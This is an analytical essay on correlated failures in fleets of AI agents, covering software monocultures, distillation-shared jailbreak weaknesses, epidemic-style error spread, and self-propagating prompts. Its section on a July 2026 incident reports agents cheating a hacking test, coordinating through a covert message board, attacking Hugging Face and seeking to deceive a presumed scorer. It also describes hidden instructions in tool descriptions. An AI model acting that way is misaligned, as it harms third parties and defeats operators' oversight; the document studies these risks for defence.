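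Geer and colleagues' argument explains well why Heartbleed and the finger flaw reached so many machines. Birman and Schneider explain why a company might still prefer uniform machines, since most organisations struggle to configure even one system well. Neither argument fits the CrowdStrike outage well, because there was no attacker and experts had written the faulty file centrally, as the case for uniform machines recommends. The update channel that makes identical machines easy to patch can also break them all, and artificial diversity offers little protection when the harm is a crash.

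### Where the comparison with language models breaks down

The harness, the message router and the libraries around a language model are ordinary software, so these cases apply to them directly. The argument for central configuration may be stronger for copies of a model than for desktop computers, because a new copy follows whatever instructions it gets and carries over no habits from an earlier setup.

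Berkeley's programmers repaired the finger daemon by replacing one function with a safer one, but no single line in a model's weights makes it misread a sentence. The developer can train the model further, which may change other behaviour, or add a filter for certain inputs, which may miss reworded versions.

Artificial diversity is also harder to add to copies of a language model than to ordinary software. Randomizing memory positions works because attackers need to know those positions and users don't. A language model responds to the meaning of its input, and a misleading instruction exploits the same ability to follow text that makes the model useful. In experiments by Fortuna and Bertalanič and by Nitarach, giving copies different prompts did little to stop them from sharing errors.

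In other respects, language models are easier to deal with. A provider that keeps the weights on its own servers can restore an earlier version for everyone without sending technicians to customers. Because outputs are sampled randomly, an input that makes one copy fail may not affect another, whereas the CrowdStrike file caused the same crash at each restart. But restoring a model does not undo the code its workers have already merged or the messages they have sent.

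The failures may also be harder to see than a computer crash with a blue screen, because a worker that has become slightly worse at checking code still returns reports in the usual format.

### Updates, outages and protocol flaws in 2025

OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, and users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28. The update had done well in routine evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users, but none of the release tests measured flattery. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. As with CrowdStrike's wildcard, the tests did not cover what was faulty. In teams of workers, such an update would be most harmful in the verifiers, because they might all become more willing, on the same day, to approve bad work.

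A fault at Anthropic took longer to find. From August 5, 2025, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. The error affected 0.8 percent of requests at first and 16 percent in the worst hour, on August 31. Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4. It said its evaluations had missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The weights were intact throughout, so the failure came from the software that served them, and it affected only some of the copies at any time.

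On November 18, 2025, many people could reach neither ChatGPT nor Claude. Both services relied on Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for a large share of the web. According to Cloudflare, a database change had doubled the size of a file that its software uses to recognise automated visitors. The file now exceeded the software's limit of 200 entries, and as it spread through the network, the programs that handled traffic crashed. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours. As in the CrowdStrike outage, a company had quickly distributed a data file with a number of entries that its own code could not handle. An operator who used Claude as a backup for ChatGPT might have lost access to both during those hours, even though the models were different.

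The Model Context Protocol, the common standard for connecting models to tools, has had flaws of two kinds. In July 2025 the security company JFrog disclosed a critical error in mcp-remote, a program that connects AI applications to tools on other computers. A malicious server could exploit the error to run commands on the computer of anyone who connected to it. People had downloaded the program more than 437,000 times, but that figure includes repeat downloads and is a poor measure of how many people were connecting to untrustworthy servers. The error was in one program, and its maintainers could fix it with an update.

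The other kind of flaw comes from the standard's design. Each tool comes with a description in ordinary language, which the harness puts into the model's context so that the model knows how to use the tool. A malicious supplier can hide instructions in the description. Rewriting the connecting software would not help, because its job is to deliver the text. Birman and Schneider saw this danger in web standards. A team running on several different models would still be exposed to it wherever those models follow the hidden instructions.

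### Weaknesses that models inherit

Operators who want to avoid these problems by using several models need to know whether the models have different weaknesses. Many developers now use distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, and this may pass on weaknesses along with abilities. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measured this by counting how many different attacks it takes to break a whole group of models. If k is the smallest number of attacks that together break a chosen share of M models, then

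systemic adversarial robustness = k / M

Suppose an attacker can break each of six models. The measure is 1/6 if one attack works on all of them and 1 if each model needs its own attack. Testing the models one at a time would not distinguish these cases, because it shows only that each model can fail. M exact copies that always give the same answer to the same input score 1/M, the lowest possible value for a group that an attacker can break.

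Checking every possible combination of attacks would take far too long, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search step by step. They look for one input that breaks as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeat the search on the rest. The number of attacks found this way can be higher than the minimum needed to break every model, but never lower. For a group of eight models, it can in theory be up to 3.1 times the minimum, even if every search finds the best attack on the remaining models.

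The first test of the method used small programs that recognise handwritten digits. Breaking a group of 20 programs with different architectures and training took more attacks than breaking a group that differed only in the random numbers at the start of training. When 20 varied programs were trained on the answers of one teacher model, the number of attacks needed to break 85 percent of them fell substantially, although each individual program was about as robust as before.

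For language models, the attacks were strings of text added to harmful requests, and a model counted as broken if it gave a harmful answer. One group contained five Qwen models and one Llama model, and the other contained eight models from five developers. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained both groups on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and then on reasoning from Claude Opus. The table gives the average number of attacks needed to break every model in a group:

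| Group | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Eight models | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |

The number fell at each step, though neither teacher was consistently worse. In a third group of ten small models, systemic robustness at 85 percent coverage fell by 15.0 percent during distillation, while average individual robustness fell by only 5.3 percent. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues conclude that distillation from a common teacher makes models share more weaknesses.

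The digit experiment supports this better than the language-model results do. Small individual losses can greatly weaken a group even if the models have nothing in common. If an attack has a 90 percent chance of breaking each of six models independently, it breaks all six 53 percent of the time. At 95 percent, that rises to 74 percent. Training on another model's reasoning can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, whichever model is the teacher. The six original models had no safety training, so some may have avoided harmful answers only because they were poor at following instructions. A comparison group in which each model learned from a different teacher would help distinguish weaknesses the models share from a general weakening of each model.

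Even so, the results give operators a reason to ask how a second model was trained. A checker from another company may share many weaknesses with the model whose work it checks if both learned from the same teacher model.

Another approach is to produce several models that fail on different inputs. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study how often k trained models all misclassify the same input. They start from a replicable training method, one where two runs with the same random choices will probably produce the same model even from different samples of data. The random choices then largely determine the model, so training k times on one sample, with new random choices each time, gives models that err almost independently. The chance that all of them misclassify a given input shrinks exponentially with k, to an extent that depends on how replicable the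 method is.

The guarantee is useful when any one checker can stop a bad result, but not when nearly every run gets the same input wrong. Cohen and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, the amount of data must grow with the logarithm of 1/γ, where γ is the chance of joint failure that the operator will accept. Lowering that chance from one in 100 to one in 10,000 could therefore require twice as much data. Their proofs concern classifiers. The developer of a large language model would face a more basic obstacle, because each additional training run repeats the largest expense that the copies were supposed to share.

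## How errors and attacks spread through a shared channel

CrowdStrike's faulty file was a common shock that hit many machines at once, whereas the Morris worm spread by contagion, from one machine to the next. An operator has more time to stop contagion. If thirty workers all start by reading a project file with a wrong instruction, all thirty have the error within a minute. If instead one worker puts the instruction in a message, and every worker that accepts it passes it to one more in each round, the number of misled workers goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 30. Blocking messages after the second round would protect 26 workers, but it would not help with the project file, because every worker reads that directly.

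An error or attack spreads when it can reach other workers and they accept it. A shared protocol lets it reach them, because workers use a common folder or message format and often have instructions to act on what they find there. Workers that share a model are also susceptible to the same messages. Suppose a misleading message convinces one model in five and has to pass through five workers in a row. If each worker runs on a different model picked at random, the chance that it gets through is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five are copies that respond identically, the chance is 1 in 5. The chance for real copies is somewhere in between, because their contexts differ and their outputs vary randomly.

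### When an error grows

In March 2026, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, described the spread of an error with equations like those for an epidemic. They follow one false statement, such as a wrong version number for a software library, from round to round. A worker has adopted the statement if its output asserts it or depends on it. Let s_i(t) be the probability that worker i has adopted it by round t. Then

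s_i(t + 1) = (1 − δ) × s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × f_i(t)

Here δ is the chance that a worker drops the error in one round, whether by forgetting it or by checking it. The last factor, f_i(t), is the chance that at least one of the workers whose output i reads passes the error on:

f_i(t) = 1 − the product of (1 − β × s_j(t)) over every worker j that i reads

The transmission probability, β, is the chance that a misled worker convinces a given reader in one round. If β is 0.3, a worker that reads two misled colleagues adopts the error with probability 1 − 0.7², or 51 percent.

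While the error is still rare, the equations for all the workers simplify to

s(t + 1) ≈ ((1 − δ)I + βA) s(t)

In this version s(t) is the list of all the workers' probabilities, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. A is a table of who reads whom, with a 1 in row i and column j if worker i reads worker j's output, and a 0 otherwise. Its largest eigenvalue, ρ(A), measures how strongly the network multiplies what passes through it. In the long run the error is multiplied by about (1 − δ) + βρ(A) in each round, so it grows if

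βρ(A) > δ

In a star of ten workers, the orchestrator reads the output of the other nine, and each of them reads only the orchestrator's. If the orchestrator starts with the number 3 and the others with 1, replacing each worker's number with the sum of the numbers it reads gives the orchestrator 9 and the others 3. Every number has tripled, so the eigenvalue is 3. In a full mesh, each of the ten workers reads the other nine. If all start with 1, all get 9, so the eigenvalue is 9.

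| Ten workers arranged as | ρ(A) | Error grows if β is above | Threshold for β if δ = 0.3 | Long-run growth factor if δ = 0.3 and β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 3 | δ/3 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Full mesh | 9 | δ/9 | 0.033 | 1.15 |
| Two separate meshes of five | 4 | δ/4 | 0.075 | 0.90 |
| One-way chain | 0 | never | never | 0.70 |

With the values in the last column, an error would die out in the star but roughly quadruple in ten rounds in the mesh, even though both use the same model.

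Correct information travels along the same links as errors. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) studied a network of agents that all ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash. Well-connected agents helped spread true statements when the agents were reliable and false statements when they were not.

### How well the model fits

Xie and colleagues first tested their equations on networks of five agents over five rounds, with twenty trials per network. The "error" was a random codeword, and an agent counted as infected once the codeword appeared in its output. They chose the β and δ that best matched the measured spread. The mean squared error was between 0.0008 and 0.0045, or a typical gap of 3 to 7 percentage points between the predicted and measured spread. On records of simulated attacks during realistic tasks, the mean squared error averaged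 0.029, or a gap of about 17 points.

These fits are only weak evidence for the threshold. Each one used two adjustable parameters to match four points. The fitted δ was never above 0.025, probably because the agents had no reason to correct a meaningless codeword. In the five-agent mesh, βρ(A) was 0.37 × 4 = 1.48, far above the δ of 0.025. A real test would also need some teams below the threshold, to see whether errors die out there.

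The threshold criterion can mislead when applied to a chain. The chain's eigenvalue is 0, so the criterion never predicts growth, yet the codeword reached 92 percent of the agents in the chain. The criterion describes long-run spread, but a chain of five agents is too short for that to matter, and an error can reach all of them even if each one passes it on only once.

Xie and colleagues also planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in teams of three or four agents, built with six frameworks. The notice reached every agent in five frameworks and 89 percent in the sixth, although the teams included reviewers. In the two star-shaped frameworks, an error that began with the supervisor reached everyone, while one that began with an ordinary worker reached only 10 or 16 percent of the team. A single β for the whole team doesn't explain this difference well, because the supervisor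 should soon have picked up the error from the worker and passed it on. Perhaps workers are more likely to accept what a supervisor tells them than the reverse.

The wording of a claim also changes β. A bare false claim rarely affected the final result, but when Xie and colleagues presented the claim as company policy, it succeeded in 85 to 100 percent of runs in five of the six frameworks. They describe their criterion as a heuristic, not a calibrated prediction of risk.

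The proposed defence is a program that compares the claims in each message with claims it has already confirmed, and returns contradictory ones to the sender. In one star-shaped team, the strictest version reduced the final spread from 80 to 4 percent. But βρ(A) was still above the fitted δ, so the criterion predicted growth. The defence slowed the error enough that the job ended before the error had spread far.

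### Why a larger fleet does not dilute a common shock

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity, compare a fleet of agents to a banking system. Banking systems can absorb most losses because one bank's trouble is usually separate from another's. Nagaraj and Lee prove that this protection fails for agents that share a model, measuring risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases.

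Suppose each worker has a 1 percent chance of failing in a year, independently of the others. In the worst 1 percent of years, an average of about 4.4 percent of a fleet of 100 would fail, but only about 1.3 percent of a fleet of 10,000. If there is also a 1 percent chance each year of a common shock that stops half of the workers, about half of the fleet would fail in the worst 1 percent of years, whatever its size.

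Agents that respond to each other can create a common risk even without a common shock. In a simple version of this idea, let h be a worker's chance of failing, a its chance of failing without any influence from peers, and b the strength with which it follows failing peers. Then

h = a + b × h, so h = a / (1 − b)

If a is 1 percent and b is 0.5, h is 2 percent. If b rises to 0.9, h rises to 10 percent. Nagaraj and Lee show that when agents defer to their peers more under stress, their failures gain a common factor. This could happen among agents that run on different models if they start following each other when unsure. An operator who bought several models for safety would then lose some of the benefit when it was most needed.

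Nagaraj and Lee recommend segmentation, dividing the fleet into groups that can't reach each other. The table above shows why this can help. Splitting the ten-worker mesh into two meshes of five lowers the eigenvalue from 9 to 4, and an error that would have grown now dies out. An error that did grow could reach only five workers. But a bad project file that both groups read would still mislead all ten. Segmentation also works less well if it blocks only technical access. A compromised agent that can't change the other group's files but can still send it messages can persuade the agents there to do the damage themselves.

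Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot remove the risk from a common shock, and that operators should limit in advance how much they depend on any single model. The conclusion is strongest for irreversible harm, where their proofs assume that a review cannot catch the action in time. An operator who can delay and check such actions has more options. The numbers in their examples are illustrative, and they leave estimating real ones to future work.

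### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through a test of hacking skills, intending each to work alone. Faults in the test left many agents with tasks they could not solve in the permitted way, and some of these agents looked for ways to cheat. They discovered they could leave messages for each other in an internal system that supplied software packages. About 1,200 agents used the main message board created this way, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

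OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the results for METR, which evaluates AI models. About 95 percent of the agents were copies of one internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The timing suggests that the attack spread from agent to agent. Within a day of one agent reporting a first successful break-in, the share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent. Many agents had noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that the group made individual agents' misbehaviour worse.

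But some of the behaviour arose without contact between agents. OpenAI had replaced the package system on July 6, which erased an earlier message board. By July 8, new agents had created two more boards, about five hours apart, and the agent that created the second didn't know about the first. Copies of one model facing similar problems apparently found the same solution separately.

A mistaken belief about the test is harder to classify. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers the test required. They didn't simply submit them, because they believed a scorer would read their records and reject any answer obtained improperly. They spent days looking for ways to deceive this scorer, although OpenAI had apparently never included such a check. The founder of the main board passed the belief to a later agent with the same task, which then directed hundreds of others.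 *Interactive Alignment* (2026) treats this as cultural transmission. However, the agents had originally based the belief on a published paper about the test. Several copies could have read the paper and independently drawn the same wrong conclusion, which would make the error a common shock.

To learn why agents joined the attack, Wijk and colleagues also had an AI system label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could receive more than one label. The system labelled 97 as looking for information about the scorer, 25 as following another agent's assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. So most agents had a reason of their own to join, though they learned of the opportunity from the board. The researchers did not have time to check these labels in detail.

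Anderson considers it unclear how strong the spread was, because agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The METR investigation can't settle this, since its records cover only agents that used the board. Giving similar agents the same impossible tasks, with and without a board, would show how much the messages changed their behaviour.

Training may also have contributed. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator made them more willing to defer to other agents. If so, this deference was part of a trained protocol, and every copy had it before any messages were sent.

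Agents also sometimes used the board to restrain each other. One agent asked the others whether it should email the owner of a private dataset. Another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. But no agent tried to alert a human to the attack, and only a handful considered it.

### Is the spread easy to stop?

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which Anderson cites for the view that such spread is currently easy to mitigate. Researchers had been building self-copying prompts since 2024, according to the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026). *Mind Viruses* tested ideas that spread by persuading agents to pass them on. The researchers had a language model repeatedly rewrite a prompt and kept the versions that spread best.

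In one experiment, six agents shared a coding project, and one of them had instructions to spread an idea by message. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread in teams running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not in teams running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas, such as a love of whales, generally spread more easily. Ideas spread much less when the instructed agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to convince the rest.

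Another experiment tested whether an idea could survive a long series of short conversations. After each one, the software erased the agents' contexts and left only their files. If p is the chance that an infected agent infects one it meets, the idea tends to spread when each infected agent meets more than

1/p

other agents. The result depended heavily on where an agent stored the idea. The harness placed one file, which the agent could edit, in its system prompt at the start of every session. Agents that had saved instructions for some action in this file infected 55 percent of the agents they met, so two meetings each would be enough for the instructions to spread. When the instructions were in another file, the rate was 17 percent, and it would take about six meetings. An operator could therefore weaken the spread by stopping workers from editing the instructions that they read at startup.

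The choice of model mattered just as much. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass on even harmless instructions of this kind, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A fleet of copies would therefore be almost entirely immune or widely susceptible, depending on the model.

A short warning in the system prompt made agents almost completely immune to self-spreading ideas. The warning still worked when Papadopoulos and colleagues evolved new prompts to overcome it, and some of the warned agents persuaded infected partners to remove the instructions. A shared protocol helps here, because the operator can write the warning once and give it to every worker. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found no sign that such ideas had spread very successfully on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and they call the risk "real but currently limited".

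That conclusion may not apply to what happened at OpenAI. The evolved prompts told agents to copy a text and pass it on, an instruction that a wary agent can recognise. The messages on OpenAI's board mostly contained discoveries that helped agents with their own goals, and a warning about self-spreading ideas might not have made agents ignore a useful discovery. Anderson also suggests that the ideas most likely to arise and spread in real groups may be hard to reproduce in an experiment.

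Newer evidence about what models pass on to their own later sessions is less reassuring. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (October 2026) tested whether a harmful or undesirable goal given to a model carried over from one session to the next. The goal carried over in every model tested, and the rate of misaligned action ranged from 21 percent of runs for Claude Opus 5 to 85 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro had been among the most resistant models when Papadopoulos and colleagues tested it with messages from other agents. The experiments differed in many ways, but a model that rejects a suspicious message from another worker may still act on a bad goal from one of its own earlier sessions.

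## One well-tested protocol or several different ones

An operator with a fixed budget can spend it all on one coordination protocol or divide it among several. Aircraft makers face the same choice with flight software. In *N-Version Design Versus One Good Version* (1997), Les Hatton asked whether to pay for one exceptionally good program or for several less good ones that vote. By Hatton's account, Boeing took the first approach with the 777, and Airbus at least partly took the second.

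Several programs are better than one if voting among them reduces failures more than spending the same money on a single program would. Suppose an ordinary program fails on one input in 1,000 and a vote among three such programs fails on one in 10,000. Voting then makes failures ten times rarer, so three programs are the better purchase unless the money for the extra two could improve a single program by more than that. Hatton favoured several programs, even though they often fail together, and expected their advantage to grow as the required reliability rose.

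Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, checked that expectation against Knight and Leveson's 27 missile programs, removing the worst ones in stages to imitate a better development process. With all 27, the average single program failed 19 times as often as the average group of three. The factor fell to 7 without the four worst programs, then rose to 47 without the nine worst and 92 without the fifteen worst. These results broadly support Hatton.

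A second experiment, with 20 programs and simulated sensor failures, showed the opposite trend. Voting helped by a factor of only 2 to 5 in the four conditions where single programs were most reliable, and by factors of 12 and 64 in the other two. Littlewood and colleagues concede that neither experiment was meant to answer this question, but the opposite trends show that several versions are not always the cheaper option. In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha took limited development time into account and almost always preferred one reliable version, according to *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009).

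### What aircraft and spacecraft designers chose

Airbus develops its flight software under strict rules and also uses different kinds of computer in case those rules fail to prevent an error. Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris explain in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* that each flight-control computer has a command channel, which moves the control surfaces, and a monitoring channel, which uses different software to check the command channel. If their results diverge significantly, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over.

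Airbus also installs two types of computer. On the A380, the primary and secondary computers have different processors, specifications and coding tools. According to Sommerville's *Airbus fcs* (2004), different teams wrote their software. Traverse and colleagues consider the secondary computers more robust because they have fewer functions.

The difference helped on two reported flights. On an A320, both primary computers overheated after the air conditioning failed, because a batch contained a component that could not withstand the specified temperatures. On an A340, an unusual failure of one component temporarily disabled all three primary computers. Both failures began in hardware, so they provide little evidence about whether different software is worth its cost.

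The differences can also disappear unintentionally. As the number of electronics suppliers fell, Airbus's two design teams became more likely to pick some of the same parts, so they now agree in advance to pick different ones. An operator choosing a second language model has a similar problem, because two companies may have trained their models on outputs from the same teacher model.

NASA started from the opposite design for the Space Shuttle, running identical software on four primary computers so that the Shuttle was protected if one broke. NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System* says that the original design had no backup for these four. Engineers reconsidered because one software error could affect all of them, and because the scheme that kept them synchronised was complex.

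Chevers, in *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes*, describes how a different contractor came to write backup software for a fifth computer. Humphrey and Price, in the next paper in the same volume, add that NASA rejected a second full version as too costly. The backup was smaller, and the crew had to switch it on by hand. It took only essential data from the primary computers, compared the four copies of that data and checked that the values were reasonable. It sent no software-generated data back, so it could not corrupt the primary system.

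To save money, the backup's developers still reused data from the primary system's tests. In one test the two systems agreed closely but were both wrong, and the developers then added some independent analysis.

The link between the primary and backup systems caused a problem before the Shuttle's first flight. *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (Garman, 1981) describes how technicians tried and failed to start the backup software on April 10, 1981, about 20 minutes before the first scheduled launch. According to NASA, the backup could not communicate with two of the primary computers, and controllers called off the launch. Chevers writes that the fault was a timing error in the primary system, and that later analysis showed the Shuttle could have flown successfully with it.

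NASA had planned to remove the backup after the test flights but kept it because programmers continued to change the primary software and find errors in it. According to the National Academies' *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996), no crew had yet needed the backup. It may still have been worth having, since it was meant to protect against a rare disaster, but its benefit is unmeasured, while its drawbacks were clear from the start.

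### Two protocols at half the budget

Suppose an operator who spends the whole budget on one protocol gets a 1 percent chance each year that the protocol fails and stops every worker. If the operator instead develops two protocols at half the budget each, and gives each to half the workers, suppose that each has a 2 percent chance of failing. Let r be the correlation between the two failures. The chance that both fail is

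0.02² + r × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0004 + 0.0196r

This is below 0.01 only if r is below about 0.49. The chance that exactly one fails, which stops half the workers, is

2 × (0.02 − 0.0004 − 0.0196r) = 0.0392 × (1 − r)

| Correlation r | All workers stop | Half the workers stop | Splitting pays if a total stop costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% | 3.92% | 4.1 times a half stop |
| 0.2 | 0.43% | 3.14% | 5.5 times a half stop |
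| 0.4 | 0.82% | 2.35% | 13.4 times a half stop |
| 0.6 | 1.22% | 1.57% | never pays |

Whatever r is, splitting doubles the expected number of stopped workers, from 1 to 2 percent of the workforce. Splitting makes sense only for an operator who can cope with losing half the workers but not all of them.

The two groups also have to exchange work, so someone has to write and maintain a program that translates task claims, status terms and progress notes. Suppose a total stop costs $10 million, a half stop costs $1 million and r is 0.2. The expected loss is then $100,000 a year with one protocol and about $75,000 with two. The $25,000 saving probably wouldn't cover the cost of translation. If the losses were a hundred times larger, the saving would be $2.5 million, and translation would be a minor expense.

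The translator can fail too. If its failure stops every copy, a 0.57 percent chance of failure is enough to raise the risk of a total stop back to 1 percent.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that halving a protocol's budget doubles its chance of failure. If later rounds of testing find few new faults, each protocol might have only a 1.2 percent chance of failing on half the budget, and splitting would reduce total stops for any r below 0.83. If half the budget is too little to test either protocol properly and each has a 5 percent chance of failing, splitting would reduce total stops only for r below 0.16.

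Nobody seems to have measured r for coordination protocols. The nearest figures are Chen's correlations for wrong answers to mathematics questions, which were 0.80 between runs of one model and 0.42 between different models. They fall on either side of 0.49, but a wrong answer is a very different failure from a jammed task queue.

### Remedies and the failures they address

Developing a second protocol is one way to limit shared failures. Other measures address different failures, so an operator has to know which failure is most worrying.

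| Remedy | Failure it mainly addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | A weakness in one model, or an outage at one provider | More testing, and sometimes weaker workers |
| Different prompts or contexts | Identical choices | Some prompts work less well than the best one |
| Staged release with rollback | A faulty update | Slower updates, and two versions in use at once |
| Separate compartments | Contagion | Useful discoveries spread more slowly |
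| Rate limits and circuit breakers | Many workers acting at the same moment | Delays to legitimate work |
| Checks by ordinary code | Errors that every copy would accept | Someone has to write the rules, and many errors fit no rule |
| A simple fallback mode | Failure of the main protocol | Less work gets done, and the switch can fail |

### Different models

Combining different models has had mixed results. In an experiment by Ron and colleagues, votes among different coding agents failed less often on average than single programs. But different models often make the same mistakes, as Ross and colleagues also found.

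Kim and colleagues tested 13 teams that mixed stronger and weaker models on a web research benchmark, and compared each with a team made entirely of the stronger model. The seven mixed teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average, while the six in which peers debated scored 2.0 points higher. In the pairings tested with the roles swapped, a strong model was more useful as a subagent than as the orchestrator.

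Twelve of the 13 mixtures in the test combined a strong and a weak model from the same company, so the test mostly measured the effect of replacing a stronger model with a weaker one rather than the effect of variety. The only mixture across companies, a Gemini orchestrator with GPT-5 subagents, scored 20 points lower.

The baselines for Anthropic's models also differ within the paper. One mixture of Claude models scored 0.42, 31 percent above one baseline (0.32) and slightly below the other (0.43). With the lower baselines, the averages become −9.4 and +4.0 points. Kim and colleagues measured only accuracy, so the members of a mixed team might still have been less likely to all fail at once.

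Results from other experiments conflict. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that eight agents running a mix of models outscored eight running the best single model by up to 14.28 percentage points on a logic test. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), mixed-model teams of equals produced more varied ideas than any single-model team.

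But *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) found that the variety in three runs that mixed model families stayed within the range of nine single-family runs. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that models from different families had the same blind spots when rotated through different roles in hiring, peer review and programming.

The number of companies involved is therefore a poor measure of safety, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also argues. An operator would learn more by running each candidate model on the team's own past failures. Each added model is also another participant that an attacker might control, and *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) examines when variety is worth that risk.

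### Different prompts and contexts

Prompts are much easier to vary than models. Different prompts work well when copies need to make different choices, as when Yuan and colleagues gave two copies different roles and a rule for dividing the targets, but they have done little to stop copies from making the same mistakes. Drawing new answers from the same prompt does no better, since *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* found only superficial variety across ten trials.

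Conversation can also reduce whatever variety the agents begin with. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) compared groups of agents with the same agents working alone. The groups ended up more extreme, and in 53 runs every agent that held a position finished on the same side. An operator who wants several opinions should therefore collect them before the agents start talking. Different contexts might help more than different prompts, but there is still little evidence for this.

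### Limits on acting at once

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, October 2026) simulated a stock market in which AI wealth managers held 5 percent of all shares. Each client had an agent that formed a view of the market, chose investments, checked the risk and traded. Half the agents reduced their clients' holdings when prices became too volatile, and 30 percent cut them by half after a loss of more than 15 percent. The agents were simple rules rather than language models, but Kohli matched the similarity of their views to measurements of real models.

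Joint selling was measured by how far the agents' own trading pushed the market down over five days, at a level that only the worst 1 percent of periods exceeded. The table gives the change after each measure:

| Measure | Change in joint selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular model providers | 0% |
| More personal advice | +3 to +6% |
| Random noise in each agent's views | 0 to +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
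| A limit on the agents' total trading on heavy days | −35% |
| Different settings for each agent's risk rules | −52% |
| The last three together | −63% |

Using different models did not help because the agents' views mostly led them to move money from one share to another, while the whole market fell when the risk rules made many agents sell at once. Adding noise backfired because agents kept trading on it, which cost clients up to 2.26 percentage points a year.

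Using several providers did help when false information reached only one of them. It pushed the market down by 1.05 percent when that provider had 80 percent of the agents, but by only 0.19 percent when it was one of ten equal providers. When the false information reached every provider, the market fell by more than 1.2 percent in both arrangements. Together, the three measures reduced that fall by about half.

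The trading limit acted as a circuit breaker, which blocks some activity once the total passes a threshold. Used alone, it restricted trading on 14.6 percent of days. A stricter version reduced joint selling by 59 percent but restricted trading on more than half of all days. When the ordinary version was combined with slower trading and varied settings, it restricted trading on only 0.7 percent of days.

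The combined result held up under 14 other sets of assumptions, with reductions of 59 to 70 percent, but all of them used the same basic model of how agents trade, so the exact figures shouldn't be applied to teams of coding agents. The more useful lesson is that the agents sold at the same time because they shared rules. In a team of workers, those shared rules are part of the protocol. Varying the numbers inside one protocol, such as retry times or the hour at which each worker starts a routine job, doesn't require workers to translate between protocols and may remove much of the danger.

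### Updates, compartments and checks

In a staged release, the operator gives a new protocol to a few workers first and keeps the old version ready. Such a trial would probably have caught CrowdStrike's file, which crashed machines soon after they received it. But OpenAI's update that made its model flatter people passed a trial with a small share of users.

A longer trial can catch rarer defects. If 1,000 workers each do ten tasks a day, a defect that appears once in 10,000 tasks has a 63 percent chance of showing up on the first day and a 95 percent chance within three days. A defect that appears once in a million tasks would take about 300 days to reach the same 95 percent chance. Staged release therefore protects well against frequent, obvious faults but poorly against rare ones. During the trial, the old and new versions also have to be able to read each other's files.

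Compartments limit how far an error can spread, as Nagaraj and Lee's argument for segmentation implies. Airbus does this physically by placing equipment in separate parts of the aircraft so that one event, such as an engine bursting, can't destroy all of it. But in a team of agents, compartments also keep useful discoveries within one group. OpenAI partly avoided this in its Navier–Stokes project by pooling the groups' most useful ideas.

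Ordinary code can catch mistakes that look plausible to every copy of a model. A program can refuse a merge that breaks a test, or reject a payment above a fixed limit, however persuasive the worker's explanation is. The Shuttle backup's checks on incoming data worked this way. But a check can fail if its rules come from a faulty source, as when CrowdStrike's checker relied on a wrong definition. It therefore helps if someone outside the protocol's design team writes the checks.

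### What variety costs in repairs

A team finds faults sooner when all its workers use the same protocol. Suppose 100,000 workers each do one task a day, and a fault in their protocol appears once in a million tasks. The fault will take ten days on average to appear. If half the workers use another protocol, it will take twenty, and the engineers will have a second set of faults to find. They will also have to decide whether each difference between the two protocols is deliberate or a mistake.

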